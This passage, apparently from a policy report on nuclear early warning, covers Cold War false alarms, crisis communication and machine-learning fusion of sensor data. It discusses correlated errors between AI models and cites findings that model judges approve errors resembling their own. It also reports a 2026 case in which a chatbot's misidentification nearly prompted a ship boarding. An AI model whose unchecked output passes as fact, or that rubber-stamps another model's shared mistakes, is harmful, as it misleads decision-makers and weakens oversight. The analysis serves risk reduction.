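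The National Security Archive, which published the exchange, is certain that Soviet officials read about the alarm in the American press but unsure whether their own sensors detected the alert. The message came five days after the event, so it is evidence that officials in Moscow were alarmed but not that the Soviet military reacted.

American officials argued for almost three weeks about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that the United States could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. He said such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and was disturbed by the complacency about them. The Pentagon and Brzezinski prevailed with a harsher text, which Shulman thought insulting. A mid-level official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable"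 and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government replied on 19 December that it had acted from "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a quarrel.

The State Department also briefed NATO governments on 28 November, while they were debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. It wanted to keep Moscow from using the alarm to cast doubt on American control. The department correctly attributed the alarm to test data but wrongly told the governments that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

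After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a "chain reaction" could start when Soviet duty officers saw data on an American alert. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Brown's assurances to Carter about human safeguards did not address this possibility. When Dobrynin brought up the alarms on 16 June, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgement would prevent any danger of war. That addressed the worry that Americans might launch by mistake, but Soviet officers watching bomber crews start their engines could not know what the Americans had concluded.

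### Soviet restraint

Podvig describes several features of the Soviet system that would have limited a chain of alerts and counter-alerts. Soviet bombers did not stand ready with nuclear weapons as American ones did, so Moscow had fewer visible steps to take in reply. The General Staff expected to wait for nuclear explosions before seeking a launch order. Officers also knew that their warning equipment was unreliable, and they tended to treat odd signals as faults.

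One incident gives a rough idea of their scepticism. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If each side had reacted that rarely to a rival's alert, r would have been about 0.03. But this was a single event in peacetime, the centres may have consulted each other, and an unexpected order from headquarters is different evidence from a rival's bombers preparing to fly.

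### Suez and Cuba

On one night of the Suez crisis in November 1956, swans reported as aircraft over Turkey and three unrelated events alarmed American officers. The night often appears in lists of near-disasters as an example of alarms reinforcing each other. Phillips reports that Moscow had proposed joint military action with the United States to stop the British and French attack, and had threatened London and Paris with rockets. He also reports that the Turkish air force was on alert. If the swans caused that alert, the alarms reinforced each other in one small way, because a real military reaction made the false report of aircraft more believable.

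The rest was coincidence, and neither Phillips nor Bracken describes a Soviet reaction to a NATO alert. In the 2001 version of his list, Phillips writes that the reports arrived at NORAD's headquarters, but NORAD did not exist until 1957. Bracken's account, in which they went to the American headquarters in Europe, is more credible.

The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to the model, since American and Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same 30 days. But both sides were responding to the same confrontation, so their alerts would have coincided even if neither side had been reacting to the other's.

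Several allied alerts in that crisis lacked political approval. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow, but some of Norstad's subordinates raised readiness at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. Phillips traces this largely to General Truman Landon, who commanded US air forces in Europe and had begun alert procedures on his own initiative. Britain's Bomber Command was already on an unrelated exercise. Its commander extended the exercise and later had nuclear forces ready to launch within 15 minutes, without authority from ministers.

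Phillips thinks Soviet intelligence probably took these moves for a coordinated plan. He offers no Soviet evidence for this, but the inference would have been natural. An observer who counted alerts in four countries might have treated them as independent signs of an attack, even though a few officers had caused most of them.

### The alert of 1973

In October 1973 the United States raised its alert level so that Moscow would notice. Fighting between Egypt and Israel had resumed despite a ceasefire, and American officials feared that Soviet troops would intervene. With President Nixon absorbed by the Watergate scandal, Henry Kissinger and other officials ordered DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness for American forces worldwide. The next day, mechanics repairing an alarm horn at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan set off alarms across the base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and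 started the engines before the duty officer recalled them.

A Soviet observer who detected those engines would have had good reason to fear that the warning had turned into an attack. According to the memoirs of Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings that month, the Politburo decided not to answer the American alert. That decision is stronger evidence of a low r than the alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the alert was deliberate, prolonged and made during a crisis. But the decision depended on a small group of leaders who had time to talk, which they would not have had if missiles had seemed to be in flight.

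### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came six weeks after Petrov's false alarm and two months after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The exercise used simulated alert levels and new message formats. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness, and some reportedly prepared nuclear weapons for their aircraft.

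Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the unusual Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response, and the escalation stopped there. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board, released in 2015, concluded that Perroots and his colleagues had acted correctly but from instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviet side might be. It judged that the United States might have accidentally put relations on a "hair trigger".

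Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Nate Jones, who spent years obtaining the American records, argues that Soviet fear was real and the danger was serious. Simon Miles argued in 2020, from the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an annual exercise and did not expect an attack. American intelligence analysts also judged in 1984 that much of the alarm from Moscow was propaganda. The dispute is about what a few Soviet leaders believed, and the documents that might settle it remain closed in Russia.

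Miles is persuasive about the Soviet leadership, because a government that expected a nuclear strike within days would probably have done more than alert some air units. The alert matters for the loop even if he is right, since Perroots could detect the aircraft but not the reason for the alert. Perroots's restraint also depended partly on how little he knew about Soviet fears, and he later said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known more.

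### A record without a full cascade

No full cascade has been documented, in which a false alarm leads one side to raise its readiness, the other side reacts, and that reaction strengthens belief in the original alarm. Individual steps have been documented, such as the American alerts that followed false alarms and the Soviet alert during an exercise.

American bomber crews or command aircraft reacted to false alarms on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, and no known Soviet alert followed. This is reasonable evidence against a very high r (the chance of a Soviet reaction) in peacetime. If r had been 90%, the chance of no reaction in all three cases would have been 1 in 1,000. However, at 95% confidence, three cases without a reaction are compatible with an r as high as 63%. Outsiders also may not know of every Soviet reaction, because Russia has released almost no documents on the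 subject.

The record is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Each of the three alerts ended within about half an hour, except for one aircraft that stayed airborne, and Soviet officers had no special reason at the time to expect war. The record would also be unlikely to include a cascade that ended in nuclear war, because few people would have survived to document it. But cascades that stopped early should be far more common than complete ones, so their absence from the known record is still mildly reassuring.

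### Hotlines

A state can keep its alert from triggering a rival's by explaining it before the rival reacts. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. It carried text from the start because officials feared that leaders would misunderstand each other in speech. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately if a warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war.

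No American official used the hotline during the false alarm of November 1979. Staff dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, which left little time to write, translate and deliver a message. A short note afterwards explaining why fighters and a command aircraft had taken off would have been easy to send and might have prevented the quarrel that followed between the American and Soviet governments.

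A reassuring message is weak evidence, because a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it. If an attacker would send such a message 80% of the time and an innocent government 99% of the time, receiving one cuts the odds of attack by only about a fifth. The message is more convincing when the receiver can check it, for example if the sender promises to return its bombers to their shelters within ten minutes and then does so.

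The lines also work only if both sides use them. China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that the special line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. In *Lost Signals*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust such lines in an emergency and warns that new technologies threaten them.

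### Notice of launches

Advance notice of missile tests removes one cause of the first alarm. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a test missile launched from Florida worried US radar operators at Moorestown until they had plotted its course. Commanders then ordered that warning sites receive advance notice of test launches and follow the countdown. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range and submarine-launched missile tests, including the launch and impact areas.

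This notification channel has outlasted most others. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired (Woolf, 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*). The United States still notified Russia before testing a Minuteman III missile in November 2025 (CGTN, 2025, *U.S. conducts intercontinental missile test, notifies Russia in advance*). After a Minuteman test, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the 1988 notification agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*).

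China has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific. The United States complained that it had received only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). In August the United States and 40 other countries urged all relevant countries, in a *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), to join notification arrangements such as the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary scheme with 145 members.

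China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that the notice had been a goodwill gesture and accused Washington of double standards (China Military, *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry also criticised the call for a day's notice (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026).

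Two hours' notice of a launch would be enough for a warning officer who already had the message on screen. A longer notice period gives each government time to pass the message on, the step that failed before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. Notices cover only planned launches, so they could not have explained the American alerts of 1979 and 1980.

### The centre that never opened

The United States and Russia have run a shared warning centre once, from late December 1999 until mid-January 2000, because governments feared that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900 and that warning systems might fail or raise false alarms. Russian and American officers worked together at a base in Colorado Springs, watching American warning data with a line open to Moscow. On 31 December they saw reports of short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired into Chechnya. These were real launches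 on the night when people most expected false alarms, but the staff could identify them as no threat to either country.

On 4 June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to make this arrangement permanent with a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have worked there around the clock, sharing their warning systems' reports of missile and space launches. The reports would have contained processed conclusions, such as the time, place and heading of a launch, because neither side wanted to reveal its raw sensor data.

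At first, the governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax American equipment or who would be liable for damage during construction and operation. Neither government treated the centre as urgent enough to settle these disputes, and similar ones held up other joint projects in Russia in those years. Relations then worsened over American missile defences in Europe. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the plan, but the centre still did not open. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, ending any realistic prospect of opening it.

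The centre could have helped a Russian officer who suspected an American launch by showing that American satellites had detected none. The officer would still have had to consider whether the data was false, since an attacker can falsify processed reports more easily than live sensor displays. The centre would have done less to interrupt a chain of alerts, because the agreement covered launches but not bombers starting their engines or submarines leaving port. Those movements require a hotline message or an agreement to explain changes in readiness.

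Governments have since made only general promises. Before a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). At the summit, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

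## Machine learning in fusion and the errors models share

Software can affect a nuclear decision early, when it selects which signals staff will see. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, is starting to be used for that task. It could remove many false alarms, but it could also lead nations that exchange no data to make the same mistake if their models learned from similar examples.

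### From sensor features to an alert

In a rule-based system, engineers write every test. Wildfire detection from space is a close public parallel to early warning, and it also relies on infrared light. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes how the software behind NASA's MODIS fire maps compares each hot spot with its surroundings, then applies a series of tests to reject sun glint and hot ground. If a false fire gets through, an engineer can find the test that failed and tighten it.

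A learned model replaces these tests with numerical weights. Its developers collect past tracks, label each one as a missile or a false alarm, and run a program that adjusts the weights until the model's answers match the labels as often as possible. In use, the software reduces each new track to numbers called features, such as speed, altitude and brightness. The model combines them into one score, and the system alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

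Suppose a fusion model uses three features, each between 0 and 1. I is how closely the infrared signal matches a rocket's, M is how closely the motion matches a missile's, and R is how clearly radar confirms the object. After training, the model calculates

s = −9 + 8I + 4M + 4R

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

A track with perfect infrared and motion matches but no radar detection has s = 3 and a score of 0.95. A track with an infrared match of 0.5, a perfect motion match and full radar confirmation has the same s and score. With the threshold at 0.9, both raise an alert. Under dual phenomenology, the first track would not raise an alert without radar confirmation, but in this model a strong infrared signal can make up for a missing radar one. Engineers can see that trade-off in this model's weights, but real models can have millions of weights, too many to read it off directly.

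The score is also easy to mistake for the probability that a missile is there. If half the training examples were missiles, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. US staff face some 1,200 false alarms for every real event in their daily work, according to the Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). At that rate, only about 1.6% of tracks with a score of 0.95 would be real.

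### What a learned filter could gain

The number of false tracks is the best argument for machine learning. In 2023 Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and more sensitive satellites produce more false tracks. The service's proposed filter, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, assesses dozens of features of each track in real time. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Staff would then face about 240 false alarms for each real event instead of 1,200.

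The claim that the filter lost no real events may rest on only about 83 of them, the number the sample would contain if it had the same mix of real and false events as daily work. Losing none of 83 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a filter that discards up to 3.5% of real missiles. The ratio of real to false events is also rough. With 6,500 potential events a month, it implies only about five real ones, yet staff at Buckley may detect six to 20 missiles in one quiet shift.

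The result also depends on how engineers split the tracks between training and testing, because a model scores well on test examples that are nearly copies of its training examples. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an aerial image of farmland. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ten models averaged 0.93 with the test pixels scattered at random among the training pixels, but 0.78 with the two sets kept apart. A warning filter's score could be misleadingly high for the same reason if tracks from one launch, or one afternoon's clouds, appeared in both sets.

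Machine learning could also speed up checks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. It could also look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. That would help with faults like the one of June 1980, although a simple rule against impossible jumps in the missile count might have caught it.

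Descriptions of the Space Force filter differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Sodders writes that the aim is to reduce the false events that operators see. John Stengel, a director at the filter's developer, Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Hiding doubtful tracks saves operators more work than showing them, but then nobody is likely to notice if the filter wrongly hides a real missile.

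### How separate nations learn the same mistake

Stengel said Northrop trains the filter on real data. That is feasible for clutter, which satellites record every day, but no nation has recordings of a nuclear attack. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that developers will have to fill the gap with simulations based on intelligence about an enemy's missiles. A model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might then misclassify a new North Korean one. Allies often share intelligence, so they could build the same wrong assumption into separate simulators. If they also share recordings of test launches, their models will learn from the same few flights.

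In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained three types of drone detector on 20,000 artificial infrared images they had generated. Detectors trained only on these images performed poorly on real ones, but adding as few as 100 real images improved them substantially. The generated scenes were too smooth, so the team added noise afterwards. Two nations using the same generator would have the same flaws in their training data, even if they chose different detectors.

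Developers also rarely train models from scratch. Liiv and colleagues' detectors differed in design, but all had first been trained on the same public collection of everyday photographs. Allies often develop such tools together, as did this team from an Estonian company and a Dutch research institute.

Allies may also buy from the same supplier. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to combine battlefield data, from Palantir, an American company that also supplies it to US forces. Maven is not a missile-warning system, but if allies bought a warning system in a similar way, one faulty update could affect several nations. Any of these common origins would raise β, the shared-cause fraction, even if the nations' centres were not connected.

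### Evidence that models err together

Most measurements of shared errors come from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same public tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on about 14,000. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% among the 349 models, where choosing randomly between wrong answers would give 13%. Among the 71 models it was 60%, where random choice would give 33%.

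Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

These percentages do not apply directly to alarms. When the only answers are "missile" and "no missile", two models that are both wrong must agree. A fusion centre needs to know how often they are wrong at the same time. One measure of this is error consistency:

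k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement assumes their errors are independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, k is 0.5, and when one is wrong the other is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The rarer the errors, the closer that percentage falls to k, so for false alarms k is nearly the same as β.

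Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for models' confidence and whether they gave the same wrong answer. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a different internal design did not seem enough to prevent it. Newer models have far surpassed those in both 2025 studies, so they share more of their mistakes if the trend has continued.

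Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. If a fusion centre used one model to check another's alarm, the checking model could therefore approve an error that both tend to make.

Models that interpret images show similar overlaps in their errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The correlation between their errors, which equals k when two models are equally accurate, averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. Together the 17 models had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

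The best evidence from sensor data is Faghih and colleagues' study of farmland. The models had to name the crop or ground cover in each pixel of an airborne image with 204 bands of visible and infrared light. The ten models ranged from decades-old statistical methods to recent neural networks, and the researchers trained each one five times with different random settings. Of 39,191 test pixels, all ten models misclassified the same 1,156 in every run. If each model had misclassified its own random fifth of the pixels, the expected number that all ten missed in a single run would have been about 0.004.

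Most of these shared errors came from confusing two classes, which the dataset labels untrained grapes and untrained vineyard. The instrument recorded so little difference between their light that none of the models could separate them reliably, and better software could not easily have done so.

People's errors overlap less with those of models. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people and vision models on unfamiliar, distorted images and found values of k between 0.15 and 0.45. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of two alarms in the same hour, with a prior chance of attack of 1 in a million.

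| Source of the second alarm | k, used as β | Chance of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None, one alarm only | – | 0.09% |
| A fully independent sensor | 0 | 47% |
| A person, lowest measured overlap | 0.15 | 0.60% |
| A person, highest measured overlap | 0.45 | 0.20% |
| A model from another family | 0.53 | 0.17% |
| A model from the same family | 0.67 | 0.13% |

The values of k come from different tests in which errors were common, so the table is only an illustration. It does suggest that a second model using the same data adds very little.

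### From language and pictures to radar and infrared

Warning systems would probably share fewer errors than language models do. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, while each nation's warning models would learn partly from its own secret recordings. Radar and infrared sensors also fail for different reasons, even when similar models process their data.

Faghih and colleagues' result is the most likely to carry over to early warning, because it depends on the signal and not on the type of model. If two allied satellites record the same glint from similar angles, and the glint closely resembles a rocket's exhaust, using different software may not prevent a false alarm in either nation. But the study covers one scene, and all ten models learned from the same pixels and labels, which would be true of allies' models only if they pooled their data. The result supports adding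 a different kind of sensor rather than another model.

The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is harder to apply to warning models, because nobody knows whether shared training text causes it. No comparison of two nations' warning models appears to be public. Allies could make one by running both models on the same recorded false tracks and counting the errors they share, which would estimate β directly.

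### A score in place of the picture

In 1983 Soviet operators could look at satellite images and see no sign of a launch. Falcone and colleagues imagine an American sergeant in 2028 who cannot do this because new software shows only its conclusion. The sergeant has less than two minutes to report and cannot find out whether the model reacted to exhaust, glare or corrupted data. The argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, but it illustrates the same loss of information as the three-feature example, where a score of 0.95 could come with or without radar.

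Falcone and colleagues also explain how officers can come to trust such a system without good reason. Attacks almost never happen, so even a program that always reported "no attack" would be right in all 8,760 hours of a normal year. Officers could begin to rely on it without ever having seen how it performs during an attack.

Experiments confirm that people defer to machines. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

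Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

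In 1979 and 1980, warning officers rejected false displays within minutes, but they had direct sensor lines to consult. In 2003, Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system accepted its wrong labels. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short overview from the Bavarian research institute bidt, concludes that staff "can only believe what the machine delivers" because they have so little time. But the 1979 officers found a contradiction in only 60 seconds, so access to sensor data seems to matter at least as much as time.

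Deference to the model also weakens the human check in the table. The people in the *LAION-C* comparison judged the images without seeing a model's answer. An officer who sees the score before examining the sensor data is likely to repeat more of the model's mistakes than one who examines the data first.

### AI in warning systems in 2026

The United States has published the most. Its warning systems are semi-automated, and operators still interpret the results. The Space Force planned to put its false-track filter into operation by early 2025, but public confirmation is hard to find. In November 2026, Agahi was still describing the filter's success as a possibility.

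FORGE, a new ground system for processing missile-warning data, is a larger change. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted its data-processing software on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that by early 2027 FORGE should also support the squadron responsible for the round-the-clock warning mission. It will process all the satellites' data centrally and later add data from ground radars. Sodders does not mention AI in FORGE, but even without AI, a single program that handled both infrared and radar data could become a shared cause of errors in both.

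The Pentagon also wants AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. Agahi writes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Senior officers expect AI to play a key role in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. These are plans, and they focus more on missile defence than on decisions about nuclear retaliation.

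The public evidence on China consists mainly of research papers and does not establish what the military has installed. Richter and Tom found that several Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the quality of warning data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. The American filter study supports a modest version of this hope, because a model can learn from many examples of common clutter. It gives little support for rare events that closely resemble an attack. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was a one-time event, and a model with no similar examples in its training data could have matched it to a Trident, as the radar operators did.

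Little is public about AI in Russia's warning system. The best-known Russian automated system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union designed in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. It predates modern machine learning, and its purpose is to retaliate after an attack, not to detect missiles in flight. NATO's purchase of Maven shows that the alliance uses AI to combine military data, but there is no public evidence that a learned model issues its missile warnings.

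### Promises about human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. The 2022 pledge can reasonably cover a fusion model, because the model's alerts inform the decision, but the 2024 statement need not. Neither commitment is a treaty or provides for inspection, and Russia joined neither.

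Even the broader wording would allow a person to approve a score without being able to check it. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct independent reviews of where AI could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. The experiments on deference support Williams's concern about control, since the radiologists had full control of their diagnoses and still followed wrong suggestions.

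### No strategic false alarm traced to a learned model

Nobody has publicly traced a false warning of nuclear attack to a machine-learning model. The documented cases from 1960 to 1995 began with natural signals, real rockets, test data, faulty equipment or conventional software. The lack of newer cases is weak evidence of safety because governments now publish little about false alarms.

The closest known incident involved a written report instead of a sensor. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to a CNN story by Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen, reposted by nuclear-news as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report, sources say* (2026), armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft were in the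 air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The headline of Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) goes further than these facts, since boarding a ship need not lead to war. But the error passed through the military as an ordinary intelligence report, with no indication that a chatbot had supplied the crucial claim. Officials caught it only when they checked the material behind the conclusion.

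## How to treat allied reports that conflict, cannot be checked or stop

In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, American officials avoided a confrontation because they checked the material behind a report. Staff at a fusion centre who receive an ally's report of a missile launch need to do the same, but they have only minutes, sometimes seconds. They can save time by settling the order of steps in advance. They first check the message, then ask the ally for the raw measurement, count the physical sources, weigh the report and choose a response. If the alarm proves false, they send the withdrawal along the same route as the alarm.

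### Checking the message

Staff can check a message's time, origin and test flag, which marks data as part of an exercise, without help from the ally. If the flag is on, staff should still phone the sender before discarding the message, because an enemy can attack during an exercise and an operator can set the flag by mistake. A missing flag is only weak evidence that a warning is real, since the simulated attack of November 1979 appeared on live screens as a real warning.

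The launch time determines what staff can still do. If a missile takes six minutes to arrive and the report of its launch is ten minutes old, a siren is too late, and staff should ask whether anyone has seen an explosion. A failed link can deliver old messages in a batch when it recovers. Clock errors are harder to notice. A short-range missile may travel at 2 km a second, so if two allies' clocks differ by 30 seconds, the positions they report for the same missile at the same time will differ by about 60 km, and software may count two missiles.

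A provenance tag, if the ally attached one, identifies the sensor that produced the evidence. If that sensor is the receiver's own radar, the message adds no new evidence.

### Asking for the measurement and counting sources

Staff should request the raw measurement at once and carry on with the other steps, because the answer may come too late. If the data arrive in time, staff can process them themselves. An ally may refuse to send the data but might still say whether the evidence was infrared, radar or both, whether a person has looked at the signal, and whether any of the receiver's own data went into the assessment. In 1988, one such question by radio to the USS Sides could have revealed its captain's view that the approaching aircraft was an airliner.

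Staff then sort the reports by physical source. Suppose a centre in Seoul has an American launch report, a Japanese confirmation, a track from its own radar and an alarm on its main display. If the Japanese confirmation was based on the American satellite's data and the display repeats the American message, the four items come from two sources, one infrared and one radar. A report whose origin nobody can establish should not count as a new source. Staff can still use it to refine a missile's estimated position through covariance intersection, a method that avoids counting shared evidence twice.

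They also need to know which sensors could have detected the launch. If a Japanese radar shows nothing because the missile is still below its horizon, that is no reason to doubt a South Korean report.

### The weight of a report that may be unreliable

The earlier calculations assumed that a sensor's alarm reached the centre intact. An allied report may also be wrong because of a faulty relay, an operator's mistake or an intruder in the network. Let t be the probability that the report is trustworthy, meaning that it reflects what a working sensor found. A trustworthy report shows an alarm with probability d if there is an attack and f if there is none. An untrustworthy one shows an alarm with probability a in either case. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then

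LR = (td + (1 − t)a) ÷ (tf + (1 − t)a)

The table uses a detection rate d of 0.95, a false-alarm rate f of 0.001 and a = 0.1. Its last two columns apply the ratio to a quiet hour, when the prior chance of attack is 1 in a million, and to a wartime hour, when it is 1 in 100.

| Trust, t | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, quiet hour | Chance of attack, wartime hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 0.095% | 91% |
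| 0.99 | 473 | 0.047% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 0.008% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that an allied report is untrustworthy (t = 0.9), the report loses more than nine-tenths of its weight as evidence. Untrustworthy reports then cause more than nine in ten of the false alarms, so cutting the sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold raises the likelihood ratio only from 79 to 86. Raising trust from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it to 473. An alliance with good satellites and doubtful links should therefore spend its money on the links.

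The value of a matters as much as t. A dead line that almost never produces an alarm might have an a of 0.001, which gives a ratio of 855 at t = 0.9. An intruder trying to cause panic would send an alarm every time, so a would be 1 and the ratio at the same t would be 9.5.

More messages from the same ally add little evidence if they share a channel. Suppose two of the ally's sensors both report an alarm, and an untrustworthy channel would show either both alarms or neither. At t = 0.9, the two reports together have a likelihood ratio of about 82, barely more than one report alone. If they came through separate channels and had independent errors, the ratio would be about 6,300.

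Nobody can measure t exactly, but a centre can estimate it by recording how often an ally's reports matched events. After 100 reports without an error, the centre could be 95% confident only that t was above about 0.97, which gives a ratio of about 230. It should keep separate records for each link and each type of report, because an ally's satellite data may be excellent while its telephone summaries are unreliable.

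Staff can use the same method when allies disagree. Suppose one ally reports an alarm and another, whose sensor could also have detected the launch, reports no detection. With t at 0.9 for both, the alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 79 and the negative report divides them by about 7, for a combined factor of about 11. In the wartime hour, that gives a 10% chance of attack. If the second ally's sensor could not have detected the launch, the chance stays at 44%. Staff therefore need to know what each sensor covers before they can resolve a conflict between reports.

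### Why three nations cannot outvote one

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, shows the limits of voting, which seems a simpler way to settle a disagreement. It describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. In a network, a faulty member can be a liar or a broken machine, and it may send different reports to different members.

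One of three allied nations, A, B and C, may be faulty. A tells B that it has detected a launch, but when B checks with C, C says A reported no launch. Either C is misreporting or A sent them different messages, and B can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C is at fault, A is honest and B must accept A's alarm, so B must accept it in the other case too. By the same reasoning, C must accept "no launch" if that is what A told it. So if A is the faulty one, B and C reach opposite conclusions even though both are honest.

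Adding a fourth nation, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each goes with the majority of the three versions. If C misreports what A said, B and D still each have two true versions and one false one. If A sent conflicting messages, B, C and D all end up with the same three versions and so reach the same conclusion. In general, tolerating f faulty members without signed messages takes at least 3f + 1 members and f + 1 rounds of messages. The number of messages also grows quickly. In the original method, one report takes nine messages among four nations with one faulty member, and 156 among seven with two.

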